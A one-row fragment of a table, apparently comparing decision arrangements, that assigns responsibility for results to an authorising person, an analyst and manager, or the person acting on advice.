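| Who answers for the result | The named person who authorised this class of action | The analyst for the decision, and the manager for giving the analyst enough time and information | The person who acts on the advice |
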